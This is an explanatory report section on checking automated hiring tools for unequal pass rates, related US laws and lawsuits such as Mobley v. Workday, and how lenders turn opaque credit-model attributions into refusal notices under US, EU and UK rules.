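Developers probably need experts, partly because they can't determine from data what a good employee is. Somebody has to choose the target, as pymetrics' clients did when they chose which staff to use as examples. A recruiter who took part in that choice would at least know what a high score means. Recruiters can also point out proxies that a developer might miss, such as an employment gap, which often means maternity leave.

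### Comparing who gets through

An employer can check a model's results without understanding how it works. Suppose 200 men and 200 women apply for a job, and the model passes 60 of the men and 40 of the women. The pass rates are 30% and 20%, a ratio of 0.67. US regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a reason to investigate, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule.

The gap also has to be too large to put down to chance. Overall, 100 of the 400 applicants passed, or 25%, and the standard test is

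**z = (0.30 − 0.20) / √[0.25 × 0.75 × (1/200 + 1/200)] ≈ 2.3**

A z above 1.96 is significant at the usual 5% level. If 6 of 20 men and 4 of 20 women had passed, the ratio would still be 0.67, but z would be about 0.7 and the gap could easily be due to chance.

The check shows that women get through less often, but not why. The model might be using a stand-in for sex, or the women who applied might have had less relevant experience. To find the cause, the employer has to examine the model or change one fact at a time in real applications, as described earlier for language models. The check also doesn't establish whether the employer broke the law, because US law allows a selection method that disadvantages one group if the employer can show that it is job-related and necessary, and no less discriminatory method would work as well.

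A good overall ratio can hide problems too. Suppose a supplier's models pass 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women for finance jobs, but 30 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women for warehouse jobs. Overall, 80 of 200 people in each group pass, so the ratio is 1, but for finance jobs alone it is 0.6.

Bommasani and colleagues found this kind of masking in the pymetrics data. Across all jobs, the models recommended 58.3% of applications from white people and 52.5% of those from Black people, a ratio of 0.90. Earlier research by the supplier had pooled the results in this way and found nothing of concern. Bommasani and colleagues also tested each job separately. Of the 772 jobs with enough data, 17.6% failed the four-fifths rule for Black applicants by a statistically significant margin. With so many tests, some jobs would fail by chance, and correcting for this reduced the share to 10.6%. About 26% of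 applications from Black people were for those jobs.

Only 40% of the applicants had stated their race, and the study did not test whether the scores predicted good work. It does show that an employer should ask its supplier for results for the employer's own jobs, not an average over all clients. If recruiters work from a ranked list, the employer should also compare how many applicants from each group have their files opened, because equal numbers of men and women could pass while the first 20 names are nearly all men.

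### Hiring laws and lawsuits

New York City requires this kind of comparison. Its Local Law 144 bars employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless they have a recent independent bias audit and publish a summary of the results. The audit compares selection rates by sex and race, but the law sets no minimum ratio. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, reports fines of up to $1,500 per violation per day, although a state comptroller's audit in December 2025 found problems with enforcement.

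California applies its existing discrimination law to automated hiring systems. PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026) adds that, as of July, legislators were considering further duties to test these systems and disclose their use. In Connecticut, Mills reports, employers have been unable to use AI as a defence against discrimination claims since 1 October 2026. Colorado's new law and the EU's AI Act will also cover hiring. By contrast, the US federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission deleted its guidance on assessing the effects of AI hiring tools on different groups, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025).

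*Mobley v. Workday*, a closely watched lawsuit, is against a supplier rather than an employer. Derek Mobley and other applicants allege that Workday's screening tools discriminated by race, sex, age and disability. In May 2025, a federal court in California provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 or over to join a collective age claim. Proskauer's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* reports that Workday told the court employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications using its software, so the number of people affected could be very large. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports that in July 2026 the judge refused to let Workday appeal immediately against a ruling that let part of the age claim proceed.

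More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. On 10 November 2026, Workday asked the court to split the claim into individual cases and to reject the wider class action that the plaintiffs want. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the filings. The hearing is on 9 March 2027, and the court has not decided whether the tools discriminated against anyone.

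Much of the dispute is about what applicants can't see. To belong to the collective, they must show that Workday's AI features scored, sorted, ranked or screened them. Workday says there is no evidence of this for the overwhelming majority, because each employer decides whether to switch the features on. An applicant who receives only a rejection email cannot tell whether the employer used them. According to Workday, the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data the company handed over contains no ages. Without ages, nobody can compare pass rates for older and younger applicants.

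Workday also argues that the plaintiffs report the same rejections or silence from 112 employers that used a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that did not. This is weak evidence that the features made no difference, since people generally join such a case because employers rejected them. A better test would compare rejection rates for older and younger applicants at both kinds of employer.

A lawsuit filed in January 2026 against Eightfold, another supplier, concerns access to information rather than discrimination. The plaintiffs argue that its reports on applicants are consumer reports under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, the US law that governs credit files. If the court agrees, applicants would have the right to see the reports and dispute mistakes in them, whether or not anyone can explain the model.

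## What goes wrong when lenders cannot explain the model

US lenders have to give applicants a reason when they reject them. A lender with an opaque model typically gets its reasons from an attribution method and converts them into reason codes, the short standard phrases on a refusal notice. Even if the attribution is correct, the notice can point the applicant to the wrong problem.

### From an attribution to a refusal notice

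The conversion usually works like this:

1. The lender chooses a reference case and calculates how much each input added to the applicant's risk.
2. It combines related inputs, since a real model may contain a dozen measures of card debt.
3. It drops the inputs that helped the applicant and ranks the rest.
4. It looks up a standard phrase for each of the top few, usually no more than four, and prints them.

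For the applicant at 32%, the Shapley values were 15 points for the missed payment, 10 for high debt and 2 for the new job. In the wording of the US government's sample form, the notice would list "delinquent past or present credit obligations with others", "excessive obligations in relation to income" and "length of employment". The third reason is true but nearly useless, because if the applicant waits until the job is no longer new and changes nothing else, the risk will be 30% and the lender will refuse again.

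The choice of reference case can remove a reason from the notice. Suppose the lender compares the applicant, whose risk is 32%, with people who barely passed, as US rules allow. At this lender, people who barely passed have a missed payment, a new job and a risk of 17%. The applicant differs from them only in having high debt, so debt accounts for all 15 points of the difference and is the only reason listed. If the lender instead compares the applicant with the average of all eight combinations, the missed payment comes first. If the missed payment is a recording error, an applicant whose notice lists only debt has no reason to check it.

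Grouping can change the ranking too. Suppose a larger model has six inputs about card use that add 3 points each, and four unrelated inputs that add between 3.5 and 5. Without grouping, the top four reasons leave out card use, although it added 18 points in total. But grouping can also hide a reason. If a recent missed payment adds 9 points and a long record of on-time payments subtracts 8, a combined "payment history" reason adds only 1 point and probably drops off the list.

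The standard phrases lose more information. "Delinquent past or present credit obligations" covers both a card payment made a month late and a loan never repaid, and it doesn't name the account. Some inputs have no suitable phrase. A model might give a self-employed applicant a lower score because their income varies from month to month, and the closest phrase on the sample form, "temporary or irregular employment", would be wrong about someone who has run the same business for ten years.

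A lender can look for these problems by taking a sample of refusals, changing the facts behind each stated reason, and running the model again. If the changes barely affect the predicted risk, or if changing a fact missing from the notice would have reversed the decision, the notice is a poor guide for the applicant.

### US law on refusal notices

Two US laws require lenders to send applicants a notice, as Dankworth, Gesser and colleagues (2023) explain in *Adverse Action Notice Compliance Considerations for Creditors That Use AI*. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), which bans discrimination in lending, requires the lender to give its reasons. The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires a notice when the lender relied on a credit file, so that the applicant can see the file and dispute mistakes.

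Regulation B, which contains the detailed rules under ECOA, requires the reasons to be specific and to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Calls for Increased Specificity and Accuracy on Reasons for Credit Denials* (2023). Under the regulation's official commentary, a lender can't leave out a principal reason but doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. A lender could therefore comply without telling the applicant at 32% that high debt counts for three times as much after a missed payment.

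The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator responsible for these rules, issued two circulars about applying them to complex models. In the first, in May 2022, it rejected the excuse that a model is "too complicated or opaque to understand", as ABA Banking Journal (2022) reported. In the second, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023–03* (2024), it said lenders could not rely on the sample form's checklist if the listed phrases did not match the real reasons. For example, if a model refuses someone because of their profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be acceptable. Reasons that are too broad or vague do not comply either, according to American Banker's *CFPB issues guidance on credit denials that use artificial intelligence*.

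The CFPB withdrew both circulars in May 2025, along with 65 other guidance documents. Forvis Mazars' *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements* (2025) lists the 2023 circular among them, and America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB* mentions the one on complex algorithms. The CFPB's withdrawal notice, *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), does not dispute the documents' content. The circulars only interpreted Regulation B, so lenders must still give specific and accurate reasons, but they have less official guidance on what this requires when a model is opaque.

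The trade column *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* (Liput, 2026) reports that the CFPB restated the duty in Circular 2026-03 on 5 May 2026. The column's description closely matches the 2022 circular, so a lender should find the new circular itself before relying on it.

The CFPB changed Regulation B in April 2026. According to the regulator's own summary, *12 CFR Part 1002*, the new rule provides that ECOA does not recognise disparate-impact liability. Under this legal theory, a lender can break the law with a neutral policy that disadvantages a protected group, even unintentionally. The rule also narrows the ban on discouraging people from applying and restricts special lending programmes for disadvantaged groups. It took effect on 21 July 2026, according to GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), a report to Congress.

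Lenders must still give reasons under these changes, but they are less likely to face a federal case over a model that unintentionally disadvantages a group, a bias that opaque models can easily produce. According to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026), the CFPB received about 64,500 comments on the proposal, most of them opposed, and adopted it unchanged. The National Consumer Law Center says in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* that the rule guts the CFPB's enforcement of fair lending law. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) points out that courts may not accept the CFPB's reading of ECOA. A lender that stops testing for unequal results is therefore taking a risk.

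### Better Markets' criticism of the OCC

Better Markets, a non-profit group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, argues that bank supervisors are leaving borrowers unprotected too. In August, Better Markets (2026) complained that the April guidance on model risk excluded generative AI and agents just as these systems were gaining power over important decisions. In November it turned to the OCC's new framework for examiners. According to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026), the group objects that the framework:

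- does not address the risk that a model refuses creditworthy people without a clear reason, and lets banks decide for themselves how AI affects fair lending
- leaves out the principle that boards and senior managers are ultimately responsible for a bank's risks
- is inconsistent about whether AI is a separate category of risk.

The first objection is the strongest because the framework covers credit decisions but requires nothing of banks. The second is only partly fair. Morrison Foerster's summary includes a section on boards and accountable executives, though it describes what they "may" do. On the third, the OCC tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate risk category and says banks need not define a separate appetite for AI risk. According to Morrison Foerster, the framework says elsewhere that boards may set one. The two statements are compatible but could confuse banks.

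Better Markets might have a stronger case against the April guidance, which covers ordinary lending models but says little about explanation. When the OCC issued the guidance, it also rescinded its 1997 instructions for examining credit-scoring models, including an appendix on legal compliance.

Better Markets also wants a guaranteed explanation for every refusal that involves AI, and independent audits of lending models. ECOA already requires lenders to give reasons for refusals, so the audits would be the bigger change.

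### The EU's right to an explanation

From 20 November 2026, Article 18(8) of the EU's Consumer Credit Directive gives consumers a new right to ask for human intervention when a lender's assessment of their creditworthiness involves automated processing of personal data. They can then get a clear explanation of the assessment, including its logic and risks and how the automated processing affected the decision. They can also give their own view and ask the lender to review the decision. The directive covers most consumer loans up to €100,000, but not mortgages.

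This right is broader than the GDPR's, which under the SCHUFA ruling depends on whether the lender "draws strongly" on the score. Article 18(8) only requires that the assessment involve automated processing, so a lender can't avoid it by showing that a loan officer often overrules the model.

The directive doesn't require a particular format. A US-style notice with three standard phrases would probably not be enough, because it doesn't describe the logic of the assessment. A better explanation for the applicant at 32% would say that high debt and a missed payment each raise the risk, and raise it further in combination. It would add that removing either one would have led to approval. The person who gives this explanation also needs the authority to change the decision, or the right to a review means little.

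### The Financial Conduct Authority's experiment

The UK has no specific rule on explaining AI credit decisions, but its Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has tested which explanations help applicants challenge a wrong one. Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025), in *Credit where credit is due*, recruited 8,860 UK adults online and randomly assigned each to one of four explanations:

- A data list showed all the data available to the algorithm, including facts it did not use, with the source of each and the average for past applicants.
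- A factor list showed only the facts that the algorithm used, how important each was, and whether it helped or harmed the application.
- A combined version added sources and averages to the factor list.
- A fourth version added the exact rule behind the decision, such as approving anyone with no late payments and no debt collection accounts.

Participants imagined themselves as each of five credit card applicants and accepted or challenged an algorithm's decisions, earning money for correct answers. They could see each applicant's real details and knew that the algorithm could make mistakes. The researchers had built the algorithm, a small decision tree, from real credit files to predict missed payments.

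Two of the five decisions, one approval and one refusal, were correct. The other three were wrongful refusals. In the first, the algorithm's data wrongly listed a debt collection account when the applicant's profile showed none. In the second, the algorithm relied on one debt collection account and ignored an income of £180,000. In the third, it did not account for relevant facts, including an income of £280,000.

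The table shows the results for people with the data list, then the difference in percentage points for each of the other explanations:

| | Data list | Factor list | Combined | Combined with rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments, all five cases | 82% | −3 | −4 | −7 |
| Correct approval | 96% | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| Correct refusal | 94% | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Refusal due to wrong data | 92% | +2 | +2 | 0 |
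| Refusal due to one fact | 77% | −6 | −6 | −18 |
| Refusal that ignored relevant facts | 51% | −11 | −15 | −20 |
| Confident they could challenge a mistake | 72% | +6 | +4 | +4 |

The data list made wrong data slightly harder to spot but helped people challenge bad logic. The differences for the two correct decisions could be due to chance, and so could the difference between the data list and the version with the rule when the data was wrong. All the other differences were statistically significant.

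Belton and colleagues suggest that wrong data was harder to find in the data list because the list contained more facts to check. They also suggest that details of the algorithm's logic encouraged people to check whether it had followed its rule instead of whether the rule was sensible. The second idea has some support, because the last two versions differed only in the rule. With the rule added, the share who challenged the refusal based on one fact fell from 71% to 59%, and the share who challenged the refusal that ignored relevant facts fell from 36% to 31%.

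People given the data list did worse on the question of which fact mattered most, as expected, because the list didn't show it. They were also the least confident, and only 62% thought they had enough information, at least 12 percentage points lower than in any other group. A lender that chose an explanation by surveying its applicants would have picked one of the less effective ones.

The experiment had no group without an explanation, so it can't show that any of the four explanations was better than none. The cases were also easier than many real ones. According to the *Annex. Credit where credit is due* (2025), the applicant who was correctly refused had four debt collection accounts, used 96% of the available credit and earned £21,117. Two of the three wrongly refused applicants had very high incomes. Participants could have done well by challenging every refusal of a high earner, and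 the data list would have made that easier because it put each income next to the average of £43,166. The list might lead to more unfounded challenges when the correct decision is less obvious.

No group saw the full data list together with the main reasons, because the combined versions left out facts that the algorithm had ignored. A lender could test the full list and main reasons together on its own applicants, who could then check every entry, see which ones affected the decision, and notice if the algorithm had ignored something relevant.

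### Tests of commercial explanation tools

A list of reasons helps applicants only if the lender's software identifies the right ones. FinRegLab, a US research organisation, examined this with Stanford researchers. *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and Spiess, 2022) tested tools from seven companies, along with open-source methods, on models that predicted credit card default.

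Some of the tools reliably identified the inputs behind a model's predictions, even for complex models. No tool was best at every task, and each tool's results depended on how the lender used it. The tools' explanations were also a poor way to find a fairer model. Software that searched many alternative models did better, finding some that reduced the differences between groups with little loss of accuracy.

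These results are evidence against the claim that lenders can't get accurate reasons from a complex model. But the tests focused more on the attribution than on the finished notice, so a lender with a good tool could still make any of the mistakes described above when it groups, ranks and translates the results. The tools have also changed since 2022. FinRegLab's *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models* (2026) covers how to manage these models, not how explanation tools compare. It says machine learning can reduce both mistaken refusals and loans to people who can't repay, but makes models more technically complex.

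### The Apple Card inquiry

A lender that fails to explain its decisions can appear to discriminate even when its reasons are lawful. In November 2019, the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson complained on Twitter that Apple Card had given him 20 times his wife's credit limit, although they filed joint tax returns and she had the higher credit score. Other couples reported similar differences, and customer service staff could not explain them. The New York State Department of Financial Services opened an inquiry into Goldman Sachs, the bank that issued the card.

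The department's *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021) found no evidence of unlawful discrimination. Investigators examined data on nearly 400,000 New York applicants for intentional discrimination and unequal results. The bank could identify lawful reasons for its decisions about the customers who had complained, such as credit scores, debts, income and missed payments. Many of these customers had assumed that spouses who share their finances should get the same limit. But the bank assessed each person's own credit history, and someone who is only an authorised user of a spouse's card may have a much thinner history than the spouse.

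The report did criticise the bank's customer service and lack of transparency. Goldman Sachs had the reasons for its decisions but did not give them to its customers, so a more readable model would not have solved the problem by itself. Clearly telling the wife that her credit history was shorter might have solved it, and would have given her something to dispute if the history was wrong.

The inquiry settled only whether the bank had broken the law, which leaves open whether its approach was fair to married women. Even if it is lawful, counting only the main account holder's history in full can disadvantage wives if husbands more often hold the main account.

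### Creditworthy people refused

When an opaque model wrongly refuses a borrower, the mistake usually goes unnoticed. But a lender that avoids opaque models can also refuse people who would have repaid. Under the earlier bell-curve assumption, Alcarva's neural network would turn away about 6% of good borrowers, compared with 10% for logistic regression, while catching as many defaulters.

Applicants with little credit history probably have the most to gain from a better model. International Banker's *To Improve Financial Inclusion, AI-Powered Credit Models Must Be Transparent and Contestable* (2026) describes people who pay their rent and bills on time but have never had a card or loan. A model could assess them using bank records, for example by measuring how much their income varies and how much money they have left each month. These measures are harder to turn into reason codes than a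 missed payment. A lender that can't convert them has a legal reason not to use them, so some creditworthy people will go without loans.

### Undetected stand-ins

Reason codes are a poor way to detect discrimination because they name an input without showing what it stands in for. "Length of employment" may look neutral on every notice, even if the model uses it in a way that penalises women returning from maternity leave.

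Comparing results for men and women would reveal this, but the comparison is harder in lending than in hiring. Regulation B generally bars US lenders from asking about race or sex except on mortgage applications, so for other loans they have to estimate both, typically from names and addresses. The estimates are often wrong for individuals but can still reveal a large gap between groups.

### Useless advice and gaming

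People tend to read a list of reasons as a list of things to fix. Regulation B requires only the reasons for the refusal, so some of them, such as the new job for the applicant at 32%, may be useless as advice. The evidence that this harms real applicants is mostly indirect, such as the online experiment in which people drew conclusions that a SHAP chart did not support. A lender could add a separate sentence on changes it has tested on the model, or state that the reasons are not advice.

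More exact reasons, however, can show people how to improve their score without becoming more likely to repay. American credit-repair firms once raised scores this way on a large scale. A card's payment history could count towards the scores of its authorised users, so the firms paid people with good records to add strangers to their cards. In 2007 FICO, the main US credit-scoring company, announced that its next score would ignore authorised users. It later reversed the decision, partly because the change would have hurt spouses who shared an account, and tried to filter out the strangers instead.

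*Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) reports a field experiment in Kenya that paid people according to how they used their phones. The setup resembled lenders' use of phone data to score borrowers. People changed their behaviour in response to the rules, and rules designed to allow for this worked better than those produced by ordinary machine learning.

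Both examples involve behaviour that is easy to change and only loosely connected to repayment. Someone who pays off a debt because of a refusal notice is not gaming the model, because they have probably become a safer borrower. The risk of gaming is therefore a weak argument for keeping every reason vague. A lender can be exact about debts and missed payments, which it can verify with a credit agency. If being exact about an input would invite manipulation, the lender should consider removing that input from the model.
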